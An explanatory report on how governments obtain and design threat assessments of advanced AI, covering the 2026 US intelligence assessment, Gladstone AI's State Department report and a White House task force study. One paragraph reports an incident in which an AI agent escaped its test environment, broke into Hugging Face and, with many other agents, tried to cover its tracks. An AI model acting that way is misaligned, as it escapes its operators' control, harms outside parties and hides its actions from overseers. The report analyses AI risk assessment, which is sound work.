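# How governments obtain threat assessments of advanced AI, and how to design the bodies that write them

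## What a threat assessment of advanced AI is and who produces one

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement, written for decision-makers, of what harm an actor or a technology could cause, how likely the harm is and how soon it could come. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies have long produced them about foreign armies, weapons programmes and terrorist groups. More recently, governments have wanted them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Officials want to know whether such a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network or a terrorist make a pathogen, what rival states are doing with the technology, and whether AI systems could do serious damage that nobody intended.

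Private companies hold much of the knowledge governments need to assess threats from advanced AI, and governments struggle to hire the people who have it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration's AI policy, puts the cap on most US federal salaries at $195,200 and median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Governments therefore turn to several kinds of author, inside and outside the state, who differ in what they can find out and what they are free to publish.

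### Tests, judgements and advice

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can or will do. It is one input to a threat assessment, though people often mistake it for the whole assessment. Suppose testers find that, under test conditions, a model corrects most of the mistakes a novice makes in a laboratory protocol. An assessor still has to work out who would want to misuse that help, whether they could get the equipment and materials, what safeguards would hinder them, and how many people an attack would hurt. Testing the model does not provide that evidence. The threat may therefore be modest despite an alarming test result if the materials are very hard to obtain. It may also be serious when the result is unremarkable, if the model is cheap and the targets are badly defended.

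A policy recommendation goes further and proposes what to do, which depends on costs and values that the assessor has no special authority to judge. Separating assessments from recommendations is a professional norm in intelligence agencies. OODA Loop's opinion piece *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* gives the usual reason, which is that if an assessment fits existing policy too neatly, readers will suspect it was written to justify that policy. The norm is weaker outside the agencies. Gladstone AI, a small company, delivered its 2024 report to the US State Department as an action plan that covered both the threat and the remedy. Legislators find this combination convenient, but it gives readers who dislike the remedy a motive to doubt the threat assessment.

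### Capability and intent

Defence analysts commonly divide a threat into what an actor can do and what it wants to do. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the idea to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as an equation:

Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so if either is zero, there is no threat. A neighbour with a large army and no wish to attack poses no threat, and neither does an enemy without weapons. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations, but Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat ended through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell. The everyday version of the formula drops the words "perception" and "estimated", which obscures the fact that Singer was describing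 how one state sees another. Nobody measures intent on a scale, so the formula is a checklist of what to assess and can't be used to calculate a threat level.

The checklist works tolerably well for deliberate misuse of AI, except that the intent belongs to the user while the capability comes partly from the user and partly from the model. The assessor has to estimate how much the model adds to what that person could already do, which specialists call uplift. The assessor also has no single actor to study, because a model on public sale serves every customer who signs up, and anyone can run a copy once the developer releases its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One new release can raise the capability of all these people on the same day, even if nobody's intent has changed.

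The formula fails when nobody intends harm. If an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) deletes a hospital's records while doing a harmless task, intent is zero, so the product is zero even though the records are gone. Some researchers worry about a harder case, in which a system pursues goals at odds with its operators' wishes. An assessor doesn't have to decide whether that counts as intent, because a forecast requires only the model's propensity, which is testers' term for how often it behaves this way and under what conditions.

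The US Department of Homeland Security avoids this difficulty by defining "threat" broadly. In its 2010 lexicon, which FEMA's *Definitions* reproduces, a threat is anything, natural or man-made, with the potential to harm life, property, information or the environment, so a flood counts even though it has no motive. Risk then depends on the threat, the vulnerability of whatever it might strike, and the consequences. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged that breakdown suitable in principle. It is useful for AI because it recognizes that a hospital can lower its risk by repairing its software, even if the model and the attacker stay the same. The drawback is that such a broad definition no longer prompts anyone to ask about motives. An assessment of advanced AI needs the narrow sense of "threat", which includes intent,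 for misuse and the broad sense for accidents, and its writers should state which they mean.

### From commission to policy

Most assessments pass through the same stages. Someone poses a question, and a sponsor, meaning the agency, legislature, foundation or company that commissions or pays for the work, secures the money and chooses the authors. The authors gather evidence and reach judgements, reviewers challenge the draft, somebody decides how much to release, and officials use or ignore the result. The order is loose, since sponsors revise the question halfway through and authors start forming judgements before all the evidence is in. But mistakes at one stage affect the later ones. If the question covers only foreign governments, the assessment will miss what a domestic company's model might do, however good the evidence is.

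Law settles some of these choices in advance for the *Annual Threat Assessment*, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March. Congress is in effect the sponsor, because an intelligence statute for fiscal year 2021 requires the report. The question is which direct and serious threats the United States faces, primarily over the next year. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the US agencies, prepared the text with all of them, using information available up to 14 March. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. The judgements belong to the institution, and Gabbard told the House Intelligence Committee the next day that she was briefing the community's assessments and not her personal views (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). An outsider learns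 almost nothing about review from the published text, which contains no account of who challenged the draft or whether any agency disagreed.

### Seven kinds of producer

Seven kinds of body write threat assessments of advanced AI or supply large parts of them. One is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run US research body with a long-term agreement with a government sponsor and limits on its outside work. RAND, which operates several FFRDCs, assessed AI alongside pandemics, asteroid strikes and other catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. Another is the advisory committee, a group of mostly outside experts whom a government appoints to give advice but not to make decisions. A third is the legislative commission, a temporary body that a legislature creates for one subject. Congress created the National Security Commission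 on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and it delivered its final report in 2021. The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind, though contracts and statutes vary.

| Producer | Who pays | What it can see | Who can stop publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contractor | The agency that commissions the study | Open sources, interviews, whatever companies and officials volunteer | The agency, as far as the contract allows | Gladstone AI, for the State Department |
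| FFRDC | A government sponsor, under a long-term agreement | The sponsor's data, including secret data for cleared staff | The sponsor, through its review of the draft | RAND, for the Department of Homeland Security |
| Government testing institute | Its parent ministry | Public models, and others that developers share by agreement | The parent ministry; confidentiality terms also bind it | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department |
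| Intelligence agency | The national budget | Secret intelligence and open sources | Its own leadership, by classifying the text | US *Annual Threat Assessment* |
| Advisory committee | The government it advises | Briefings, members' expertise, secret material if members hold clearances | The office it advises, by delaying or classifying | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
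| Legislative commission | The legislature | Agency briefings, testimony, secret material for cleared members | The commissioners themselves; agencies can withhold secret passages | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
| International panel | One or more host governments | Mostly published research | No participating government alone; the chair and writers settle the text | International AI Safety Report |

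The bodies that write threat assessments seldom have both access to secrets and freedom to publish. Intelligence agencies have the most access and decide for themselves what to withhold. An international panel can publish nearly everything it knows, but its knowledge comes mostly from work that others have already published. A small contractor may have little privileged access and a client who can shelve its report, but it is faster and cheaper.

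The column on money also omits large differences in scale. By the America First Policy Institute's count, CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2024 and employed 20 to 30 people, while the British government had committed more than $330 million to its own institute. The group made this comparison while arguing for a bigger CAISI budget, and the sums cover several years. Even so, an institute with a tenth of the funding can test fewer models, so an assessor can learn less from it.

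### What the 2026 US assessment contains on AI

The U.S. Intelligence Community devotes about one page of a document of more than thirty pages to AI. The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century and report that combatants have already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They say it could also help design weapons, affect cyber operations on both sides and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They name China as the most capable competitor and note that it aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. They also note that only a few regions make the advanced chips that the largest models need.

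Little of this meets the definition of a threat assessment. The harm described is mostly loss of competitive advantage. The AI passage gives no likelihoods, although "probably" and "almost certainly" appear throughout the rest of the document. Its only firm date is a target China set for itself. Elsewhere, the document assesses that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. This judgement names an actor, an act and a year, so events could prove it wrong. The document also projects that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, so its one-year horizon did not rule out longer projections.

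On unintended harm, the agencies advise that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that the risks of AI autonomy call for careful engineering before broad deployment. This advice does not explain what loss of control would look like, which systems might be prone to it or how probable it is. The AI passage names no model or developer and cites no test results. The sections on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, where misuse of a frontier model would be most relevant, do not mention AI.

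Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the 2026 edition gave AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions, but treated it more as a force that shapes other threats than as a threat of its own. It also found that disinformation and election interference had almost disappeared from the assessment. The 2024 edition had discussed AI-generated fake content, the use of generative AI to repress dissidents abroad, and possible new chemical weapons. It also warned, according to CDO Magazine (2024), that AI and biotechnology were spreading too fast for governments and companies to shape norms. The 2026 hearing was more concrete than the document in one respect, because Gabbard described to senators a data-extortion operation from the previous August in which the perpetrators had used an AI tool against government, healthcare and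 emergency services.

These gaps have several possible explanations. The National Interest (2026), which gave the cyber analysis a strong grade, complained that the agencies hedge on specific current hostile operations. OODA Loop answered that a public document has to protect intelligence collection and avoid inflaming disputes, and that other products provide the details. The National Intelligence Council does give policymakers more in a classified setting, so an omission from the public text is weak evidence that the agencies have no view. Secrecy explains the missing likelihoods less well, because the agencies give likelihoods for Chinese, Russian and Iranian behaviour in the same text. Defense One mentioned the omission of disinformation alongside the administration's closure of programmes to counter it. The closures may explain the omission, but the document alone is not enough to tell.

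### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An accurate assessment may still not lead to action. The most widely used explanation comes from environmental research. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argued that expert knowledge is more likely to lead to action when it is credible, salient and legitimate. Knowledge is credible when users believe the evidence and reasoning are sound. It is salient when it answers a question its users face, in time for them to act, and legitimate when those affected accept the process as fair and unbiased.

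Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgements by an audience, so a defence ministry may find an assessment credible that a foreign government dismisses as one-sided. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) pointed out in an earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, that most users cannot check technical claims, so they judge by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. A minister reading a report on AI and pathogens has to judge it in the same way.

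A serious shortfall in one quality can undermine the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s covered questions that interested scientists but not the treaty governments it was meant for, which largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put its early effort into peer review and careful selection of experts, and developing countries then complained that few of their scientists were involved.

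Design choices that improve one quality of an assessment can worsen another. When officials help frame an assessment, it becomes more relevant to their decisions, but outsiders also have a reason to think that politics shaped the findings. For example, Gabbard (2026) told the Senate committee that the US document follows a set structure of priorities, and its foreword invokes the President's National Security Strategy and puts threats to the homeland first. Officials in that administration therefore get a document ordered by their own concerns. But a sceptic who notices that it no longer covers disinformation has a reason to distrust the rest, whether or not politics caused the omission.

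It is uncertain how far the framework applies to AI. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. The cases in the working paper concern water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where experts could usually publish their evidence and had no adversary reading their work. Later work, including *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, has applied the criteria to public health. But secret evidence poses a problem that none of these settings had to the same degree, because the users who most need to judge its credibility may not be allowed to see it.

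One practical suggestion in the working paper should also apply to AI. The organisers of the first US national assessment of climate change brought regional groups together early on to set the agenda, then left the analysis to a narrower circle of experts. Officials could similarly have a strong say in what question an AI assessment addresses, but no say in its findings.

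## Choosing who writes the assessment

A sponsor who never alters the findings still influences them by choosing the authors. Authors have contacts, opinions and other sources of income, which affect whom they talk to and which evidence they find persuasive. When a government wants outsiders to assess advanced AI, it usually pays a firm or asks a committee of experts, and the United States has tried both. In 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company. In October 2026 a White House task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a standing advisory committee whose members the president appoints.

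### How Gladstone AI won the work

Gladstone's founders were warning officials about AI well before the State Department paid them for a report. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, became worried in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much a language model improved with size. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of their early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers reached the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks for the State Department. Jeremie Harris briefed it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether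 to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract.

The State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*, a funding notice that matches this tender, was open to non-profits, universities and companies based in the United States. The assessment was to cover the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, especially during research and development, and to include accidents as well as deliberate harm. The price was $250,000, less than half the America First Policy Institute's figure for the median annual pay of one software engineer at an AI company. That could pay for interviews, travel and writing, but hardly for a programme of tests on frontier models.

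So the firm helped persuade the bureau that a problem existed, then won the competition to assess how serious it was. That doesn't prove bad faith. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Jeremie Harris said the founders wanted to give the government technical advice independent of big technology companies and ideological groups, and saw nobody else doing it. If he was right, the bureau had little to choose from, and an open competition protects a sponsor only when credible rivals apply. The bureau could have hedged by making a second, smaller award to a team that started out more sceptical.

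The sponsor's job probably affected the plan too. A nonproliferation bureau exists to stop dangerous technology from spreading, and the plan it received relies on supply controls, licences and an international agency, the usual tools of arms control. A department responsible for trade or consumer safety might have got a different plan from the same interviews.

### What Gladstone found and proposed

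*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, safety organisations, security specialists and contacts at the leading AI companies. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris added that the team sought out sceptics of AI risk and held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction challenged the draft analysis and recommendations. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) gives the length as nearly 300 pages.

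Harris and colleagues identified two main dangers. One is weaponisation, in which people use AI for cyber attacks, biological weapons, mass disinformation or swarms of armed robots. The other is loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues its own goals and resists people who try to stop it. They argue that the race between AI companies makes both dangers worse. A company that expects the winner to take most of the profit has much more reason to spend on capability than on security. A hostile state could then steal a model from a badly guarded American company and use it against the United States.

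The proposed measures are ordered so that each stage should allow time to prepare the next. Over the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose temporary safeguards on developers and control the supply chain for advanced AI, including exports. It would also set up an observatory to follow the technology and a task force to coordinate the agencies. While those controls slowed the spread of AI, officials would train staff, agree on warning signs, write contingency plans and fund safety research. Congress would then create a permanent regulator with the power to license AI development, and make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. Finally, diplomats would extend the system abroad through treaties and an international agency that checked compliance.

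Harris and colleagues measure the time gained with a "breakout timeline", which is how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the best one available. In their worked example, the goal is for matching GPT-4 to take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. The length of the timeline matters because a regulator that needed a year to write a rule would always be too late if a rival could catch up in three months.

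Some of the proposed measures were drastic. TIME reported that, under the proposals, Congress would make it a crime to train a model above a certain level of computing power. The new regulator would choose the level, and the authors suggested, as an example, one just above that used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Companies would need permission to train and release models above a lower threshold. The government would also "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

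The report carries a disclaimer on its first page that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that an official repeated the point to CNN. Such disclaimers let an agency obtain frank advice without committing itself to it, but outsiders can't tell which findings the officials believe. The department did not answer TIME's question about whether it had added AI to its list of monitored risks, so the public does not know whether the report influenced the one decision it was meant to inform.

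### What interviews can and cannot establish

People inside AI companies can give good evidence about what they have seen. An engineer knows how the company stores its model weights, who can copy them and how managers react to complaints. When several insiders independently describe the same lapse, an assessor has reason to believe it and knows which records to request. Gladstone's claim that security at the companies fell short rests largely on this kind of testimony. Readers can't verify the claim because many of the interviewees spoke privately, but it concerns facts that insiders could know.

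Interviews are much weaker evidence about events that have never happened. Gladstone asked technical staff at leading companies to estimate the chance that, during 2024, an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects", and the answers ran from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg reports that Edouard Harris later put the number of respondents at only five to ten. Harris called the 20% answer slightly anomalous, but said that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers. According to Egan, the report itself warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. The range is not a margin of error; it shows the lowest and highest opinions in a tiny group, and one more respondent could have widened it. The year passed without a global catastrophe, but that doesn't refute the estimates, because even the highest implied an 80% chance of avoiding one.

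The total of 200 conversations is less informative than it sounds. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that his team already knew the field's main contributors and had spoken to many of them personally. Drawing on existing contacts is an efficient way to find well-informed people, but it tends to select people who know the same people and have heard the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. To judge the sample, a reader would want to know how many interviewees doubted the risks, how many worked for the same employer, and whether they were all asked the same questions.

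On loss of control, Harris and colleagues conceded that they had no direct empirical evidence on whether a future system more capable than people would behave dangerously or safely. They relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Some relevant evidence came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that investigators later found nearly 700 agents had taken part and had tried to cover their tracks. The case supports the modest claim that AI systems can get out of their operators' control, which interviews in 2023 could not have settled. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk, because the agents were pursuing a test objective that people had set.

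### Critics, replies and a political fund

After TIME gave him a summary, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. He also asked whether a ban on open models would push developers to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that the authors had looked hard for ways to avoid recommending that ban. They kept it because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. This answers the objection that the ban was careless, but not Allen's point that American law wouldn't bind developers in Europe.

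Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, endorsed a social media post that apparently criticised the survey as unscientific. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he saw plenty of hype and doubted that human-level AI was near, but he liked the supply chain proposals and considered many of the security threats real. He also wanted more attention to present harms such as biased algorithms and deepfakes. Press coverage led with extinction, but Bader's reaction shows that a reader could accept much of the plan without accepting the most frightening forecast.

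The authors conceded in advance that some of their recommendations might be flawed, that specialists should check them, and that too much regulation could harm innovation. Egan also noted that regulation could prove harmful if the technology developed more slowly than expected. These qualifications don't fix the survey's flaws, but they make the report more careful than its headlines.

Beall caused a different kind of trouble by leaving Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It launched the day the report came out and aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Jeremie Harris replied in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* that the State Department had asked Gladstone for neutral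 technical analysis, that the firm had taken no outside funding, and that it had no part in Beall's timing. Beall praised the report and added that "now, the real work begins".

Nothing in this record suggests that the fund influenced the findings. But it gave sceptics an argument, because a co-author was now asking donors for money to act on a supposedly neutral assessment. This damaged the report's legitimacy, and readers who distrust the process are unlikely to study the evidence patiently. A sponsor can easily reduce this risk by asking bidders to disclose planned political work and to wait some months after publication before starting it.

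### What became of the recommendations

By late 2026 the United States had adopted parts of the plan, dropped some of them and taken up others again, but it isn't clear that any of this happened because of Gladstone. By October 2024, developers of the most powerful systems had to report safety tests, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). But that requirement came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, before Gladstone delivered its report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

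Chip controls followed a similar path. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a much broader framework covering access to computing power worldwide. Trump rescinded it, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described a shift towards promoting American AI abroad. The government also moved directly against the proposed limits on open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises Trump's July 2025 plan as removing regulations and supporting open-source AI, while keeping model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures.

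The proposed regulator does not exist, and companies have trained several generations of models beyond GPT-4 without a licence. Officials have improvised instead, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone's access. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan account that draws partly on Reuters, describes this episode and lists pending bills. Senators from both parties were negotiating a power for the government to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court. A House bill would let the homeland security secretary order AI products shut down.

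Those bills have had a better chance of passing since the midterm elections of November 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 and 67, so he expects a strong standalone law to be difficult to pass and thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, are more likely. Allen said in 2024 that the government would probably not change its approach without some outside shock. The agent attacks of 2026 may be that shock, in which case any change will owe more to them than to the report.

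### The Super Intelligence Force commissions a study

The Trump administration took a different route. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported that in September 2026 the president promised an "AI Force" in a post that also called the fear of a dangerous superintelligence a hoax. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force and named four officials to lead it. Jay Clayton, who now holds Gabbard's old post as director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the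 force has no authority in statute. It therefore depends on its members' existing powers and the president's backing.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists three areas for the study:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies
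- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability", which presumably covers keeping AI systems within limits and deciding who answers for them when they stray

The list resembles Gladstone's, which gave cyber attacks and biological weapons as its main examples of weaponisation. "Model control" is close to Gladstone's "loss of control". The study excludes jobs because the force left workforce and economic effects to the Department of Labor. The force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It did not discuss new laws or rules, though NDTV reported that the White House promised to consult AI developers, consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and the police.

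The advisers have little time. According to a Reuters report that CNA carried, the White House set up the force for 120 days, which end on about 12 February 2027. The White House has announced no separate deadline for the study, but the advisers need to finish well before the force makes its recommendations or expires. PCAST can at least begin at once, because its members already hold their appointments. A committee that already exists can start sooner than a firm that still has to bid, even though contractors are supposed to be the quick option. Gladstone, a contractor, delivered about sixteen months after the tender.

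Four months leaves the advisers little time to collect new evidence, and the government's own sources are weak. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The administration has since renamed the centre. Two former officials told reporters that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House mentioned the science advisers' study instead of answering the specific questions. A four-month committee review cannot replace a laboratory that tests models, but it might help if the centre shared its unpublished results with the advisers.

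The task force is also missing an obvious partner on cyber attacks. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) reported early on that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works with the companies that run power grids and hospitals, had no visible role. A month later, experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the task force could stumble without CISA. Utilities are used to telling this agency where their systems are weak.

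At its next reported meeting, on 12 November, the force discussed encouraging critical industries to report AI-powered attacks and national standards for incident reporting by developers, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. News reports up to early December mention no findings from the science advisers. PCAST accepted the commission from a Republican administration when Republicans also controlled Congress, but because of the election, Democrats will probably control both chambers when it reports.

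### The case for and against David Sacks

Clayton announced that David Sacks would lead the study. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. A month before his new appointment, he said that fears of AI harming people were overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

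His supporters have reasonable arguments. He knows the industry and the president listens to him, which makes it more likely that somebody will act on the assessment. He has not denied that the risks exist, and told CBS News that caution was warranted. In May 2025 he called mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but argued that people had hyped them beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). And if a known sceptic finds a serious danger, other sceptics will listen.

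That last argument can be made more exact with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. A reader's new odds that the risk is serious equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

chance the author warns if the risk is serious ÷ chance the author warns if it is not

Suppose the reader must rely on the author's verdict and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious. The percentages in the next table are invented for illustration.

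| Author | Warns if risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Reader's belief after a warning | Reader's belief after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known sceptic | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |
| Known worrier | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

Readers learn a lot from a sceptic's warning or a worrier's reassurance, but they learn little when either reaches the expected verdict. This is why Gladstone's alarm persuaded few people who doubted it, and why a calm report under Sacks would persuade few who are frightened. Authors can partly avoid this problem by publishing evidence and reasoning that readers can check, because readers then depend less on their trust in the author.

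Part of the case against Sacks is that he opposes one of the possible remedies. In August 2026 he ridiculed a proposal for testing and approving models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. On 7 November, when he was already running the study, he predicted that Democrats would use such approvals to build a surveillance and censorship state. A finding that some models are too dangerous to release untested would strengthen the case for that policy. He may still report such a finding, but if he doesn't, a Democratic committee chair would have good reason to doubt that he looked for it.

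Other leaders of the task force have taken positions in advance. On 12 October, before the first meeting, Kupor argued that slowing American development would not stop rivals, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. In the same interview he said that the government should verify companies' safety claims independently, which is a better sign for the study. On balance, including Sacks was defensible, but he was a poor choice to lead alone. Adding a co-leader known for taking AI risk seriously, with a right to publish a separate opinion, would have kept Sacks's access to the president and made a reassuring conclusion far more believable.

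### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, amid complaints that industries were steering policy through private committees. The Act generally covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It therefore covers PCAST, but not the Super Intelligence Force as long as all its members are federal officials.

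A committee under the Act must have a charter that states its purpose and estimated cost. Its members must hold a fair balance of views for the job it does, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may influence its advice inappropriately. It must announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep minutes and make its papers available. A federal employee approves the agenda and attends each meeting. The committee can close a session to protect information such as classified material or trade secrets, but an official must justify the closure in writing.

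Each of these rules has gaps. The Act doesn't define "fairly balanced", and courts have found the requirement hard to enforce. In a 1989 case about a food safety committee, the three judges on a federal appeals panel in Washington disagreed about whether a court could rule on balance at all. The Act doesn't require a study of AI risk to include a certain number of people who worry about that risk, or to have a neutral leader.

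Federal regulations on openness usually let a subcommittee meet in private if it reports to its parent committee and the parent actually discusses its work before adopting it. A small group under Sacks could draft the whole study in private, and the public might see only the meeting at which the full council approves it. Clayton can separately exempt committees that serve his own office if he decides that national security prevents them from complying, but that exemption shouldn't cover a study by the president's council.

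Conflicts of interest are mostly covered by other laws. Outside experts on advisory committees often serve as special government employees, and a criminal statute then bars them from working on official matters that affect their own finances. But the ban covers only "particular" matters, which focus on specific parties or an identifiable group such as one industry, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a broad study of AI risk qualifies. Officials can also waive the ban when the need for a person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Many members disclose their investments to the government in confidence. The ban does not apply to members who serve as representatives of an industry, because they are openly there to speak for its interests.

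The Federal Advisory Committee Act largely does not cover contractors. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in 1989, and a year later an appeals court held that it did not apply to an expert panel that a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. A firm like Gladstone can therefore choose 200 interviewees, hold workshops with officials and write its conclusions without public notice or a balanced membership, unless its contract requires them.

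When a committee breaks the Act, the remedy can be severe, but it comes late. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding the Interior Department to use a scientific panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the panel had violated the Act. An agency that wants to rely on an AI assessment therefore has a self-interested reason to comply, but a lawsuit that ends after the decision has been made does little for a critic who wants a better assessment.

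### A checklist for choosing

A sponsor should answer the five questions below before anyone proposes a name, because people easily find reasons to choose a candidate they already like. The same questions apply to other producers, including an FFRDC with cleared staff.

| Criterion | Question to settle | If a contractor writes it | If an advisory committee writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | When must officials decide, and can the authors finish before then? | Count the months for bidding as well as the work | Use an existing committee if time is short; appointing a new one takes months |
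| Expertise | Does the question need judgement, or technical tests that somebody has to run? | Ask who will do the work, and add a specialist reviewer from outside the firm | Assign a technical staff; eminent members rarely have time to do the analysis |
| Access | Which secret files, companies and test results are essential? | Secure written promises of access before signing | Check clearances, and obtain results from government testers |
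| Cost | What evidence can the budget buy? | Price interviews and model tests separately | Budget for staff and testing, even if members work unpaid |
| Conflicts | Who gains if the assessment is alarming, and who gains if it is reassuring? | Require disclosure of other clients, earlier lobbying and planned political work | Publish members' relevant interests and any waivers, and appoint leaders with opposing views |

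## Paying for the work without letting the sponsor set the answer

Besides choosing the authors, a sponsor can shape an assessment by choosing the question, editing or withholding the text, and deciding whether to give the authors more money. The choice of question probably matters as much as the editing that people usually worry about, since a narrow question can leave readers misinformed even if nobody changes the answer.

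Authors who hope for another contract can guess which findings would annoy the sponsor and soften them before it sees a draft. Because the sponsor does nothing, an investigator would find no deleted passages or angry emails. A one-off job, such as Gladstone AI's for the State Department, reduces this pressure but doesn't end it, because a small firm is always looking for its next client.

### What an FFRDC's long agreement protects

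The US government has long used FFRDCs partly to deal with these pressures. The basic provision is *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules. It reserves these centres for special long-term research needs that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. A centre gets more access than a normal contractor to sensitive government data, other suppliers' proprietary data, and the agency's staff and buildings. In return it must work objectively and independently in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor.

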